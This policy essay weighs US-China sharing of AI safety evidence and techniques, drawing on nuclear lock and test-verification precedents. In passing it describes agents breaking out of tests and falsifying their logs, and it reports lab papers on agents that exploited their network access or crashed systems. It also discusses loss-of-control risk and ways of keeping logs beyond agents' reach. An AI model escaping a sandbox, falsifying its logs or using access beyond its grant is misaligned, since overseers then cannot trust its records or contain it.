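Priorities probably explain part of it. A major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people might lose control of very advanced AI but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term (AI Safety in China). In a May 2026 headline announcing results from its monitoring of frontier models, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

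A recipient can also adopt one part of a safety package and ignore the rest. An army has good reason to want reliable systems, but much less reason to install safeguards that make them refuse orders. Sharing both could therefore produce the bolder rival RAND fears, even if the researchers cared only about restraint. Evidence of a danger is less likely to have this effect. A commander who learns that hundreds of agents broke out of a test and falsified their logs has a reason to delay using agents and has received nothing that makes them work better.

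American researchers may get little of this kind of evidence in return. Colville examined Chinese laboratories' technical papers and found reports of agents that had exploited the network access they were given or crashed internal systems. None described an escape from a properly secured environment or an incident on somebody else's systems. China's rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws that one of its models had found, and now says it will publish such findings through state databases.

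Colville notes that American law does not generally require public disclosure either, and that OpenAI and Anthropic made disclosures despite weak legal oversight. Whether the lack of reciprocity matters depends on the purpose of sharing. It is a good reason to refuse a joint project in which each side is supposed to contribute equally. But a warning meant to prevent an accident in China is worth sending even if China shares nothing in return, because the sender also benefits from avoiding the accident.

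### Keeping safety apart from trade

Both governments have already mixed AI with trade. Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for concessions on rare earths, and issued new chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen summit. China now argues that banning distillation is an unfair trading practice, according to Trivium China Podcast. If officials negotiate over safety and trade in the same talks, either side can withhold a safety measure to get a concession on something else.

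The wider rivalry has also hurt cooperation on nuclear security, which is unrelated to tariffs. In 2016 the two countries opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing. Official engagement has since broken down, according to NTI (2026), an American non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats. But experts from both countries met at the centre on 28 and 29 July 2026, as part of an unofficial dialogue held several times since 2018. Thorpe, writing for NTI, warns that any diplomatic event between the two countries can turn into a contest over unrelated disputes, and presents the expert dialogue as a way to keep cooperating anyway.

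NTI helps run the dialogue and naturally thinks it worthwhile, but the meeting did take place when officials were not meeting on the subject. The main limitation is that experts cannot commit their governments to anything, so they can agree on how to describe an incident but cannot guarantee that anyone will report one.

*Finding Safe Zones for Science*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, suggests cooperating in areas where the gains are large and the cooperation can survive political shocks, whether by nature or by design. In AI safety, this would favour a published reporting form over a joint test that needs an export licence, because researchers can keep using the form during a quarrel even if a government withholds the licence.

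### Locks for nuclear weapons

People who want to share safety technology with a rival often cite the permissive action link, an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviet Union about the idea. They acted out of self-interest, because a rogue Soviet officer might have fired at an American city. They described the principle and left Soviet engineers to design their own locks.

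Later attempts to cooperate on such technology with China and Pakistan failed. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these cases and argues that political interest in helping a rival is not always enough. An idea can be explained in conversation, but more complex safety technology requires experts to work together and pass on unwritten know-how, which makes each side worry about what else will leak. Ding finds that such transfers depend on the two groups of experts having built trust beforehand. RAND draws the same lesson for AI and recommends getting to know Chinese specialists now, even if there is little to share yet.

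The history fits that lesson, but it also fits other explanations. American and Chinese weapons scientists began visiting one another in the 1990s, but the contacts collapsed at the end of the decade amid accusations of Chinese spying. After 2001 the United States helped Pakistan guard its weapons but did not supply the locks. American officials feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons closer to launch, and Pakistani officials feared that American locks might contain a hidden off switch. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much difference earlier friendships would have made. The cases also show when governments agreed to share, but not whether sharing prevented a launch.

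Some AI safety work resembles the lock. Any laboratory can apply, in its own way, the principle that logs should be kept where the agents cannot change them, and doing so does not make its model more capable. The British researcher could email that principle to her Chinese colleague today. Filters that check a model's answers, sealed test environments and rules requiring a person to approve certain actions are also separate from the model itself.

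The analogy with warhead locks is much weaker for work on a model's training. A lock is separable from the warhead, so an engineer who learns that a code should block arming learns nothing about building a bigger bomb. Alignment training isn't separable in this way, because it changes the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge and skills. Interpretability research is even harder to separate, because its purpose is to explain how the model works.

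Warhead locks also differ from the filters on open-weight models. An army that owns a warhead controls whether the lock stays on, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's filter. Giving the developer a better filter would therefore protect only the people who use the model on the developer's own website.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. By 1988 the United States had still not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could judge the size of Soviet tests from distant earthquake sensors. That August, Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and in September an American team measured a Soviet test at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

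The Americans' preferred method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. As the shock wave spread, it crushed the cable, and the visitors could estimate the explosion's power from how fast the cable shortened, without taking the weapon apart. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory at the time, has credited the experiment with starting the friendships that helped American and Russian scientists secure nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

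This precedent is closer to a sealed AI evaluation than the locks are. The two sides agreed on a quantity and a way to measure it, and they tried the method on real weapons before relying on it. An American and a Chinese laboratory could begin the same way, with a test that matters to both and a result that neither minds the other knowing.

But the power of an explosion is a single physical quantity, so two competent teams should get nearly the same answer, whereas a model's hacking ability has no natural unit. If the Chinese team got 20 percent and the British team 45, each could accuse the other of cheating when they had only used different tools. To prevent this, they would have to agree on an elicitation method, and so reveal it to each other. The measurement would also go out of date quickly, because a developer can retrain its model the day after the inspectors leave. The inspectors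 would have to come back or find a way to check that the model in use was still the one they had tested.
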